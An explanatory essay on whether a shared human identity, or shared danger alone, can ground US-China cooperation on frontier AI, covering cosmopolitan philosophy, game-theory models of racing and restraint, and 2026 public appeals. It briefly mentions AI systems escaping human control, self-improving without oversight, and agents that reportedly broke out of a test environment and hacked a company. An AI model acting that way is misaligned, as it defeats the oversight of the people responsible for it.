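# Shared humanity as a foundation for cooperation on AI security

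## What it means to treat humanity as one team

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, called for slower development of the most capable AI systems. Politicians in Washington answered that the United States had a race to win. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned that rushed regulation would lose that race to China, and President Trump, who wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Beijing did not want a slowdown either. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government sees such calls as an American attempt to stay dominant, although President Xi Jinping had warned in June of a "loss of control" over the technology.

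One proposed solution is for people and states to see themselves as members of one human team facing powerful AI, and to cooperate on security for that reason. The idea has roots in ancient philosophy. Some of its critics fear AI as much as its advocates do.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Humanity is one team" can mean that every human being has equal moral worth, whatever their country. It can also describe shared human identity, the feeling of belonging to humanity as a group, which psychologists measure as identification with all humanity. It can refer to a common interest, an outcome such as survival that each side wants for itself, whether or not it cares about the other. Or it can mean that states, companies and peoples have the capacity to agree on a plan and carry it out together. A good football team has all four, so the word "team" makes them easy to confuse.

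Yet each can hold without the others. Equal worth is one example. The philosopher Nussbaum (1994) observes in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* that parents love their own children far more than other people's without thinking them morally more important. If two such parents want the last place at a school for their children, each can accept that the other's child matters just as much, even though they feel no bond with each other, want opposite outcomes and do nothing together.

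People can profess a common human bond without treating each other as equals or living in peace. In early modern Europe, some natural law theorists believed that nature had given all humans a fellow-feeling that united them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), Europeans sometimes used this idea to justify war against distant peoples, whom they accused of violating the common bond in an "unnatural" way.

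Common interest can also exist on its own. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent federation, with a congress to settle their disputes and a joint army against any member who defied it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, since every prince stood to gain. But he also thought the princes would never set it up of their own accord. Joint action can exist on its own too. Rome brought the whole Mediterranean under one political power, and an empire can make its subjects act together regardless of what they feel or want, and without treating them as equals.

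Because of these gaps, we can learn little about whether two governments could keep a treaty from a survey in which most people identify with humanity. We also can't infer from a fear both governments share that their citizens feel like one people.

### From Diogenes to Kant

Equal worth has the longest history of the four, under the name cosmopolitanism. The word comes from Diogenes the Cynic, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. When asked where he came from, he replied that he was a *kosmopolitēs*, a citizen of the world. For a Greek of his time, citizenship meant service to a particular city. Diogenes was mostly denying that he owed special service to Sinope, his birthplace, and there is no sign that he wanted a world state.

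From the third century BC, the Stoics gave practical advice about whom to serve. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, they reasoned that a good person serves other human beings as well as possible. Since nobody can serve everyone equally well, they concluded that people should ask where they could do the most good and be ready to move abroad to do it. On a strict reading, compatriots have no extra claim in this choice. A moderate reading gives them some extra weight, which other considerations can outweigh. The early Stoic Chrysippus counted only the wise and virtuous as citizens of the cosmos, but the Roman Stoics included everyone because they held that all human beings have reason.

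By the end of the eighteenth century, the question had become about institutions. Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian-born baron active in the French Revolution, applied the standard argument for the state to the whole world. People submit to a common authority because it gives them security. Separate states have no common authority over them, he argued, so they too should merge into a single republic of all individuals. Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) proposes a more modest arrangement, with three conditions for lasting peace. Each state should have a republican constitution, under which citizens are free and equal before the law. These states should join a voluntary league that keeps the peace but has no power to coerce them. Every state should also receive foreign visitors without hostility, though visitors gain no right to settle or conquer.

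Kant feared that one power ruling over all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Later writers often cite this as his verdict on world government, but the political philosopher Pogge argues in *Cosmopolitanism* that the passage attacks a universal monarchy won by conquest. On his reading, Kant considered a world republic correct in theory and proposed a league of states as a substitute because states refuse to give up their freedom. If Pogge is right, Kant did not object to unity in principle. Kant's example is also a reason to be wary of professed universalism, since he placed all rational beings in one moral community while holding to a theory of racial hierarchy and defended European colonialism until the 1790s.

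### Equal worth does not settle the institutions

Philosophers now distinguish two views that Cloots combined. Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every human being has equal moral worth, whatever their country. Institutional cosmopolitanism is the further view that there should be world-level political institutions that reflect this equal worth.

Pogge's definition of the moral view has become standard, and Mikalsen (2019) sets out its three elements. Individualism means that what ultimately matters is how individual people fare; nations and other groups matter through their members. Universality gives this status to every living human being equally. Generality makes each person a concern for everyone, so that an American official cannot leave the safety of people in China to Chinese officials alone, or the other way round. (Pogge later split universality in two. All-inclusiveness puts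 every human being into the count, and impartiality counts them all in the same way.)

Pogge considers it an open and partly empirical question whether treating humanity as one team requires a world state, because the answer depends on which arrangement would serve everyone's interests best. If a world state carried a serious risk of tyranny or civil war, equal concern for all would be a reason to oppose it. In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992), he proposed spreading authority over several levels of government, from local to global, so that no single level holds it all. By contrast, *Moral Cosmopolitanism* argues that only a global coercive power is likely to deliver what ambitious liberal cosmopolitans promise.

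The dissent has force against a programme of global justice, which makes demands about poverty and rights in every country. It has less force against a narrow agreement on dangerous technology, which only requires states to refrain from certain things. Someone who accepts all three of Pogge's elements could support an AI treaty between sovereign states, an international inspectorate or a world authority, and would have to choose among them based on evidence about how they work.

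### Widening circles, or roots

A separate dispute concerns loyalty. Nussbaum borrows an image from the Stoic Hierocles, who pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles containing the self, immediate family, wider family, neighbours, fellow citizens and, outermost, all humanity. She wants people to draw the circles toward the centre, so that distant people matter to them more like near ones. In her view, people can keep their local attachments but owe their first allegiance to humanity. She thinks special care for one's own is justified mainly because it benefits everyone, as it does when particular adults look after particular children.

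Critics replied in the same magazine, Boston Review. The most useful reply here, *Patriotism for Cosmopolitans*, separates moral principle from identity. A person can believe that foreigners' interests count equally and still think of themselves as an American first. The reply also argues that most effective help across borders passes through states, which can ask for sacrifice only if their citizens feel some loyalty to them. *Spheres of Affection* criticizes world citizenship more bluntly, objecting that it has no known list of benefits and duties and no known calendar of celebrations. In *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism*, Nussbaum gave up two claims she had tentatively endorsed, that duties to humanity always come first and that local duties are only a way of carrying out universal ones.

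*The Ethics of Identity* (Appiah, 2005) argues against the second of those claims and defends a position called rooted cosmopolitanism. Appiah distinguishes thin relations, which hold between any two people and carry moral duties, from thick ones, which grow out of a shared past and identity. Thick relations cannot exist without partiality. A friend who stood by you only because an impartial calculation recommended it would not be much of a friend, and Appiah thinks loyalty to a people can work the same way. He wants "partial cosmopolitans", who favor their own people and are cosmopolitan only in part.

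Appiah's argument partly supports the one-team proposal. He points out that a nation is already an abstract tie among millions of strangers, and that Ghanaians of his father's generation had to work to develop national feeling despite older loyalties to clan and ethnic group. So humanity's size alone does not prove that people can't identify with it. But he also believes that people live better in political communities smaller than the species, and these communities have to persuade each other because nobody can settle matters between them by decree. Even governments convinced of human equality would therefore have to negotiate over AI.

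### Why danger from AI crosses borders

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist or are in development at a given time. Loss of control and misuse are two kinds of danger that recur in the debate about it. Loss of control happens when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Misuse happens when a system does what its user wants and that user wants to do harm, such as a terrorist group planning an attack or someone trying to disrupt an economy.

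Nussbaum used pollution to argue for global thinking: "The air does not obey national boundaries." Software crosses borders even more easily, because computer networks let an AI system or its user reach a target abroad without leaving home. CBS News reported that American researchers used AI in September 2026 to expose a flaw in WeChat, an app that more than 800 million people in China use. They were not attacking anyone, but a hostile group with the same tools could have looked for the same flaw. AI models also cross borders. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) describes how Chinese companies release many of their models openly and American companies have adopted them. A country that regulates its own laboratories carefully can therefore still be exposed to a mistake made elsewhere.

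Some dangers from AI are shared more equally than others. A government may hope to use AI against another, in which case the two want opposite things. Misuse by terrorists is closer to a common problem, since both governments would like to prevent it. Loss of control is the clearest case of a shared danger, if it is as severe as those who fear it believe, because an AI system that no one can stop would also endanger the country that built it.

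### Why states race anyway

States that face a common danger may still speed up AI development. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make its rivals less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict. Each sees what the other can do but cannot be sure of its intentions, so it prepares for the worse case, and its preparations look like a threat. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China fit the pattern. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to keep them so that democracies have a lead that lets them slow down, while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposals a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News.

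In AI, the result is usually called racing, which means developing systems faster or with fewer precautions because a rival might otherwise get ahead. The opposite is restraint, which means slowing or limiting one's own development, or opening it to inspection, to reduce a danger to others as well as oneself. Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore quoted by CBS News, describes the two countries as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" in which both would be safer with restraint, but each speeds up "to avoid falling victim to the other".

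A prisoner's dilemma requires a specific ranking of outcomes. Each state most prefers to race while its rival holds back, followed by both holding back, both racing, and holding back alone. With that ranking, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so even a state that fully trusted its rival to hold back would race to gain the advantage. But if each state believes that racing alone could end with a system nobody controls, and so ranks joint restraint first, it will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Capri's remark about fear of falling victim fits it at least as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma.

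How the two countries could come to cooperate depends on which game they are in. In an assurance game, each needs confidence that the other will cooperate, which could come from verification, or checking that the other is keeping an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change how they rank the outcomes. Penalties could do this, and in principle a shared identity could too, if it made each side care enough about harm to the other to give up the advantage of defecting.

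### The positions, and what divides them

Those who put humanity first argue that people and governments should treat the whole species as their side and therefore accept restraint. Others think shared danger is enough for rivals to cooperate, even if they have no affection for each other. Thomas Hobbes considered leagues between sovereign states "profitable for the time they last". Advocates of a national or democratic lead want their own country or alliance to stay ahead in AI and bargain over safety from that position. Some critics object that talk of "humanity" hides disagreement and power, since someone has to decide what the species wants. Others doubt that the species is the right boundary, because animals, and perhaps some AI systems, may have interests that count.

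This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on facts. Whether restraint is a sacrifice or simply prudent depends on how much of the danger would fall on whoever races. The case for a shared identity requires that people identify with humanity strongly enough to give something up for it, and evidence that a non-human threat increases this feeling would strengthen the case. The few officials and executives who make the decisions must feel it too, and the Cold War offers some evidence on this. The case from shared danger depends more on whether rivals can check each other's AI development without exposing their secrets. Those who want to secure a lead first must show that the leader would use it to proceed cautiously and that the pursuer would not take more risks to catch up.

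## The case for putting humanity first

People who want governments to put humanity first claim that those who build or permit dangerous AI owe restraint to everyone it could harm, including foreigners. They also predict that people who feel they belong to one species will keep cooperating when self-interest no longer gives them a clear reason to. That prediction could be false, but the duty could still exist even if nobody honored it.

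### The argument from consent

The moral argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every human being has equal moral worth, whatever their country.
2. A few governments and companies, by the way they develop frontier AI, impose a risk of catastrophe on everyone.
3. Most of the people who bear this risk have not consented to it.
4. It is wrong to impose a grave risk on people without their consent if one could reasonably avoid doing so.
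5. So the people who make decisions about frontier AI owe restraint to people outside their borders.

The first premise is moral cosmopolitanism, and the second has support inside the industry. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development could speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories may be wrong, and people who build a technology have some reason to believe in its power. But if they are right, much of the harm would fall on people outside the industry. Economists call this an externality, as when a factory pollutes the river its neighbors drink from.

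Devin Kim, president of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, says AI development has so far lacked "meaningful democratic input or public accountability". This is too strong for Americans, since they can vote out politicians who decline to regulate AI companies, but a farmer in Kenya has no say in Washington or Beijing. The premise that people have not consented is therefore strongest for foreigners, who are the people the conclusion is about.

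Without the word "grave", the fourth premise would imply that ordinary driving is wrong, because it endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Most people accept the danger from cars because it is small, because pedestrians also benefit from roads, and because an injured person can claim damages. These reasons don't carry over well to a risk of human extinction. A country with no frontier AI company imposes no comparable risk in return, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive damages.

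The premise also covers only risks that people could "reasonably avoid", and AI companies can say they have little choice. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. If one laboratory stops and a less careful rival carries on, the people at risk may be no safer, so the first laboratory's managers may have no duty to stop alone. They would still have a duty to help make joint restraint possible, by supporting negotiations, accepting inspection and slowing down once enough others do. The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, and do not ask for a slowdown now.

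### One project, two ledgers

Whether an AI project seems worth its risk can depend on whose lives an official counts. Suppose, using invented odds, that an American project has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth. With 8.3 billion people in the world, that amounts to 83 million expected deaths, including 3.5 million among the roughly 350 million people in the United States. Suppose also that the project would lead to medicines that save ten million lives in expectation, all of them American because no other country gets the medicines. The project would then save a net 6.5 million American lives in expectation, but worldwide it would cause a net loss of 73 million.

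| Whose lives count | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only | 10 million | 3.5 million | +6.5 million |
| Everyone, with medicines only for Americans | 10 million | 83 million | −73 million |
| Everyone, with medicines for the whole world | 237 million | 83 million | +154 million |

An official who considers only the effects on Americans would approve the project, while one who considers the effects on everyone would refuse it, even though they agree about the danger and neither has miscalculated.

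The official could value a compatriot ten times as much as a foreigner and still have to reject the project. Of the 83 million expected deaths, 79.5 million are foreign. If a foreign life counts for a fraction *w* of an American one, the balance in millions of lives is 6.5 − 79.5*w*, which is negative once *w* exceeds about 0.08, or one twelfth. Appiah's "partial cosmopolitans", who favor their own people, could therefore accept the conclusion of the argument from consent, even though its first premise is stronger than they might like.

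In the last row of the table, foreigners share the benefits. If the medicines save lives everywhere at the American rate, they save about 237 million people, and the project passes on both ledgers. The two officials disagree only when the benefits stay at home but the risk extends abroad. Real AI systems do benefit foreigners, through medicine, science and cheap software, so an accurate world ledger would have to include those benefits. But a positive total would not mean that foreigners had consented to the risk. Someone in Kenya might reasonably turn down a 1% chance of extinction even in exchange for a larger chance that a new medicine saves her life.

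The example also leaves out what happens if the United States abandons the project and a rival builds the same system with fewer precautions. Advocates of a national lead consider that the most important factor.

### Humanity's point of view

People who have not been born yet have no say either. If everyone alive dies, no later generation will exist. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* that this is a large part of what makes extinction so bad. It threatens "everyone who could follow, and everything they could achieve". In a talk about his book *The Precipice*, Ord goes further and says that almost everything of value lies in the future, because almost all of humanity's life does.

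Counting future people makes the project look much worse, even if the official counts only Americans. If the official includes three more generations of Americans, each as large as the present one, the expected loss rises from 3.5 million lives to 14 million. That is more than the ten million the medicines would save, unless they also save lives in later generations. So a patriot who cares about his country's distant future may have enough reason to refuse, even without any concern for foreigners.

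Ethics usually starts with what one person should do, and sometimes people ask what a country or everyone alive today should do. Ord thinks they should occasionally take the perspective of humanity itself, which he describes as the hundred billion people who came before us, the nearly eight billion alive when he wrote, and the generations still to come. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, so he compares humanity to an adolescent that is quickly gaining strength and careless about long-term consequences, but has no guardian.

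Ord gives several reasons for protecting humanity from existential catastrophe, and a person could accept some and reject others. *The Precipice* considers the harm to people alive at the time, the loss of the future, and what we owe to earlier generations. It also considers the imprudence of gambling with our survival and the possibility that there is no other intelligent life in the universe. The argument about earlier generations resembles patriotism, but for the whole species. Ord says that our ancestors built everything we have and that we would betray them by failing to pass it on. This could persuade someone who feels strongly about inheritance and tradition but is indifferent to calculations about future lives.

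He admits that this way of thinking can feel unnatural "because humanity is not a coherent agent", but replies that companies and countries are also full of disagreement, yet we talk sensibly about a company's interests and a country's priorities. This is a good defense of talking about humanity's interests, but a weaker one of Ord's claim, in his talk, that humanity's future is almost entirely within its own control. Humanity has no equivalent of the board that can decide for a company or the government that can decide for a country.

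Putting humanity first can also lead someone to favor racing over slowing down together. Ord counts a permanent global dictatorship, which he calls a "world in chains", as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. An American official who took his perspective seriously and thought Chinese leadership in AI would make such a dictatorship likely could conclude that the United States should race for humanity's sake. A case against that conclusion would have to show that racing creates more danger than it prevents.

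### When self-interest runs out

The argument from consent explains what obligations decision-makers have to others but gives them no particular motive to meet them. Self-interest motivates them when a danger is obvious, close and likely to hit everyone, but danger from AI is often none of these. Experts dispute how large it is, and it may arrive after today's officials have left office. A government that expects to gain most from AI, or to protect itself best, may also feel that the danger is mainly somebody else's problem.

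Supporters of a shared human identity hope it can fill these gaps. National identity already does something similar. People who live far inland pay taxes for coastal flood defenses, even in years without floods, mostly without working out what they will get back. If people felt even a weak version of this loyalty toward humanity, governments could more easily accept an agreement that required sacrifices and keep to it when the danger looked small.

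Caring equally about everyone could lead people to act on a danger before they agree on its size, as the invented project shows. Suppose the project still saves ten million lives, all American, but the chance of extinction varies. If only American lives count, the project is worthwhile as long as that chance stays below about 2.9% (10 million ÷ 350 million). If all lives count equally, the limit is about 0.12% (10 million ÷ 8.3 billion). Two advisers who put the risk at 0.2% and 2% would both approve the project if they cared only about Americans, but both would reject it if they cared equally about everyone.

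Putting humanity first encourages restraint only up to a point. An adviser who puts the risk at 0.01% will approve the project whether or not they put humanity first. People who love humanity and think AI is safe will want it sooner, because it might cure diseases, and caring more about humanity won't persuade them to hold back.

### Three appeals in 2026

Three public appeals were made in the name of humanity in 2026, with different demands and different supporters. The most international was the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, which came out of a meeting hosted by the Vatican in July. The declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems and says that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It asks governments, companies and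 international organizations to enable a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI through verification and evaluations. It would also forbid fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt it. Finally, it calls for eliminating all nuclear weapons on an agreed schedule.

Parts of the text come close to making the argument from consent. The participants complain that advanced AI is concentrated in a few countries and corporations, and that dangerous technologies often harm people who have no access to them or control over them. The "benefit-sharing mechanisms" they call for would move the world closer to the last row of the table.

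The participants appeal to shared danger when they warn that survival is at stake, and to shared identity when they close with a line from the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". But they rely most on shared values, which Pope Leo XIV presented as common to many religions. Nuclear deterrence already rests on shared danger, since each side holds back for fear of destruction, and the participants reject fear as a basis for lasting security. Appealing to shared values may help the message reach more people. The physicist Brian Schmidt, quoted in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), reckoned that he might reach a million people and the Pope two billion. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), suggests that governments start with a narrower shared interest, keeping enough time to think during a nuclear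 crisis. He argues that they could protect that time with hotlines and advance notice of military exercises while treaty talks drag on.

Reports differ on how many people signed. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, count over a dozen Nobel laureates, while Interaksyon's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* reports more than 200 signatories in total. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, gives a matching figure for attendance, so the larger count may include attendees who did not sign. Experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended. The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) names two signatories, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege.

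The meeting included people from some rival countries. APLN (2026), a network of security experts in the Asia-Pacific, lists the Chinese scholar Tong Zhao, the Indian scholar Manpreet Sethi and the Japanese scholar Tatsujiro Suzuki among the participants, though they may not have signed. Participation was still heavily Western. ZENIT's *Here Is What the Vatican Summit of Nobel Laureates, World Leaders* (2026) lists twenty universities that the organizers expected to take part, of which one is Chinese and none is Russian. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) helped to initiate the meeting. In its *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), James Muller, a co-founder, called renewed dialogue between the United States and Russia essential. Laureates and scholars can encourage that dialogue, but they cannot make commitments for either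 government.

The March appeal has a much broader political coalition at home. Signatories include Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, along with 904 other people and 313 organizations. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It also calls for off-switches for powerful systems, safety tests for chatbots, limits on monopolies, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

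The declaration appeals to a shared human identity, with AI and the companies building it on the other side. The signatories oppose a "race to replace" human beings and say AI should serve humanity, "not the reverse". They also invoke values that American conservatives and progressives can both recognize, including family, faith, liberty and fair treatment of workers. The declaration does not call for a treaty or mention China, and it lists national security among the things that AI endangers. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead of China could therefore sign it and give up little besides the race to superintelligence.

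Its evidence of public support is American as well. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters, 80% chose human control with strong oversight and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. A supplementary statement by the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, addresses federal, state and local leaders. The signatories ask for consent when they demand "public buy-in", but they don't specify which public has to agree, and if American approval were enough, the farmer in Kenya would still have no say.

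Team Human, a campaign that a group of YouTube creators joined in October, appeals to shared humanity in its name. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Under the plan, the United States, China and other major nations would slow down together. Governments would track the specialized chips used for frontier AI, and an international watchdog would check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The campaign reasons that the danger is shared and that any country slowing down alone would be at a disadvantage in the race, so countries have to slow down together.

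The signatories include Mark Rober, whose channel has 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt. The campaign advertises more than 300 million subscriptions, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that these are neither unique people nor signatures. According to Team Human, the creators received no payment for joining, although the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors videos on AI safety. The creators give different reasons for signing. The creator of Joseph's Machines cites AI agents that broke out of a test environment and hacked a company, Lindsay Nikole wants to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos is worried about misinformation. A common identity has brought together people with different concerns, much as the motivational argument predicts, though signing an online statement requires little of them.

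People in China and Russia can choose their country on the sign-up form. But the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, so the campaign puts no direct pressure on Beijing, whose agreement its plan requires.

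## The case that shared danger is enough

While these campaigns ask people to care about humanity as a whole, a more modest proposal relies only on each government's self-interest. If AI could destroy the country that builds it, that country's government has its own reason to hold back. It can make an agreement with a rival it dislikes, because both want to avoid the same disaster. Supporters of this view have nothing against common values or fellow-feeling, but they don't want an agreement to depend on them. Such an agreement depends on officials in both countries believing that the danger is real, large and likely to reach them.

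### Common security

The idea goes back to the Cold War, when it became known as common security. In September 1980, with arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union stalled, the Swedish politician Olof Palme and an international commission began looking for steps that both sides could accept. The members came from NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, neutral states and the developing world. Five had led a state or government, and all served in a personal capacity. SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a book of papers from the Stockholm peace research institute, credits their April 1982 report with bringing the term into public debate. Egon Bahr, a West German member, claimed to have invented it, according to *Common Security* (2007), an entry in a lexicon of Asia-Pacific security terms.

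In *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, Palme (1982) told the UN General Assembly in June that no country can defend itself effectively against a nuclear attack, so even military superiority can't make it safe. Its safety also depends on what its opponent does, so it has to seek safety together with that opponent. "They can survive only together," Palme said of political and ideological opponents.

The commissioners did not try to settle who was to blame for the arms race, and Palme stressed that governments could adopt their proposals without giving up basic convictions. He did ask them to show restraint and aim for parity instead of superiority. He also wanted them to abandon "linkage", the practice of making arms talks depend on how a rival behaves elsewhere, because talks that serve both sides are not a reward for good conduct. Abandoning linkage on AI would mean that Washington and Beijing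 keep talking about loss of control even during a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

The commission's report also warned that the security dilemma could lead to a war nobody intended. A government that wants to be safe should therefore reassure its adversary. *Common Security* quotes Palme's statement that security must be achieved "not against the adversary but with him".

Fear of nuclear war does not lead to this conclusion by itself. Deterrence also relies on a shared danger, and a frightened government might prefer to keep threatening its rival. Palme needed the further premise that nobody can make deterrence foolproof and that it may one day suddenly collapse. Supporters later made large claims for his approach. *Common Security 2022* (2022), from the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), says Palme's report helped inspire Gorbachev and Reagan to negotiate an end to the Cold War.

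### Greminger's argument about the United States and China

Thomas Greminger, the ambassador who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), makes a similar case for AI in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). President Trump's talk of an AI race worries him, though he accepts that great powers and powerful companies want to use AI for their own advantage. But no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and he thinks this instinct for self-preservation could make cooperation possible even where formal regulation is out of reach. He suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring strategic rivals into talks.

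His evidence is that states with very different outlooks have worked together on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. Some of these precedents are a poor match for an AI race. A government that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer had no reason to fear that a rival would use them to dominate it. Nuclear proliferation is a closer match, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own nuclear weapons while trying to stop other countries from getting them. The precedent therefore supports an agreement to keep powerful AI models away from terrorists better than it supports an agreement by the two leaders in the AI race to slow down.

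Greminger in fact recommends something closer to the easier kind of agreement. He endorses a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a light international framework with common definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and plans for a collective response.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is encouraging in one respect. A country that launches a nuclear attack suffers mainly because its victim strikes back, while a country that loses control of an AI system could suffer even if its rival had no weapons. But the nuclear danger was much easier to believe in. Palme's commissioners traveled to Hiroshima and heard from survivors of the atomic bombs. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe on that scale, so officials have to judge the danger from theory, experiments and smaller incidents.

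### How much danger replaces how much concern

A simple game with invented numbers can show when self-interest is enough. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table gives the payoff to the state making the choice, before counting any danger from AI.

| This state's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

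As it stands, this is a prisoner's dilemma, but two additions can change that. Let *w* be the weight a state gives to the other's payoff, where 0 means it doesn't care about the other and 1 means it cares about both equally. Let *d* be the expected loss to each state when one of them races.

Suppose the other state restrains. If this state restrains too, both receive 3, which it values at 3 + 3*w*. If it races, it receives 5 − *d* and the other receives −*d*, which it values together at 5 − *d*(1 + *w*). Restraint is the best reply when

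3 + 3*w* ≥ 5 − *d*(1 + *w*), or equivalently *w* ≥ (2 − *d*) / (3 + *d*).

| Expected loss to each state when one races (*d*) | Concern for the other that restraint requires (*w*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 |

Without any danger, a state would have to value its rival's welfare at two thirds of its own to cooperate, which is a lot to ask of a government. A moderate danger reduces this to a quarter. Once the expected loss reaches 2, the state needs no concern for its rival, because the loss cancels the two extra points it would gain by racing. Danger and concern can therefore substitute for each other, and those who think shared danger is enough are claiming that the real danger is great enough to make concern unnecessary.

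Several researchers have argued that shared danger is reason enough to cooperate. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a state 5 points if neither side races but only 3 if it races alone, because they think the race would endanger even its winner. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that, if so, a rival that cares about survival might go to war to stop the project, and the hurry would make loss of control more likely. This argument works best against people who expect AI to be extremely powerful, since someone who expects only a useful economic and military edge can reject it and still want to race.

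### Why self-interested states still need trust

When the shared danger is large, a state does best to show restraint if its rival does, but it also has to worry that its rival will race. Suppose neither state cares about the other (*w* = 0). Each loses 3 if only one races and 3.5 if both do. Subtracting these losses from the original payoffs gives a new table.

| This state's choice | The other restrains | The other races |
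|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −3 |
| Race | 2 | −2.5 |

Joint restraint is now the best outcome for both sides, and neither has a reason to abandon it. But if both are racing, a side that stops alone lowers its payoff from −2.5 to −3. This is an assurance game, so the result depends on what each side expects the other to do.

Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to the other showing restraint. Restraint gives the first state an expected payoff of 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3. Racing gives it 2*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*), or 4.5*p* − 2.5. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 1.5*p* ≥ 0.5, which means when the state thinks there is at least a one-third chance that the other will show restraint.

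An official who thinks the rival is only 40% likely to comply should therefore still choose restraint in this game. The threshold is low because restraint leaves the state a full point better off than racing if the rival complies, and only half a point worse off if the rival races. If a second racer added no danger, so that the loss when both race stayed at 3, the state would need to be 50% confident that the rival would comply. If the loss when both race reached 4, restraint would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did.

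Verification can raise *p* between governments that distrust each other. Even imperfect verification is enough if it lifts each side's confidence above the threshold. It can also help when the danger is small, if a state that catches its rival cheating can respond in time. In the original game without danger, suppose a cheater has a chance *q* of being caught early enough that the other state races too. Cheating then yields 1 with probability *q* and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*q* on average. Once *q* reaches one half, that is no better than the 3 points from joint restraint. But if the cheater can turn a secret head start into a decisive lead, catching it later may be useless.

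More detailed models support the same conclusion. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a game in which two companies can each speed up or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company's AI goes beyond what safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, holding back to a safe pace is stable, but racing by both is not. At risk levels in between, either can happen. The companies in the model care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also counted the harm to society would find it easier to hold back. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. They think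 the results may also apply to the United States and China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence. In the model, a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. The paper plots two levels of technological uncertainty. At the lower level, for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, its formulas imply that a state should join a rival's pause if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. For it to pause while its rival races, that ratio would have to be about 8.9. Between those values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so trust matters over a wide range. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its thresholds shift considerably with the assumptions about uncertainty and the winner's advantage.

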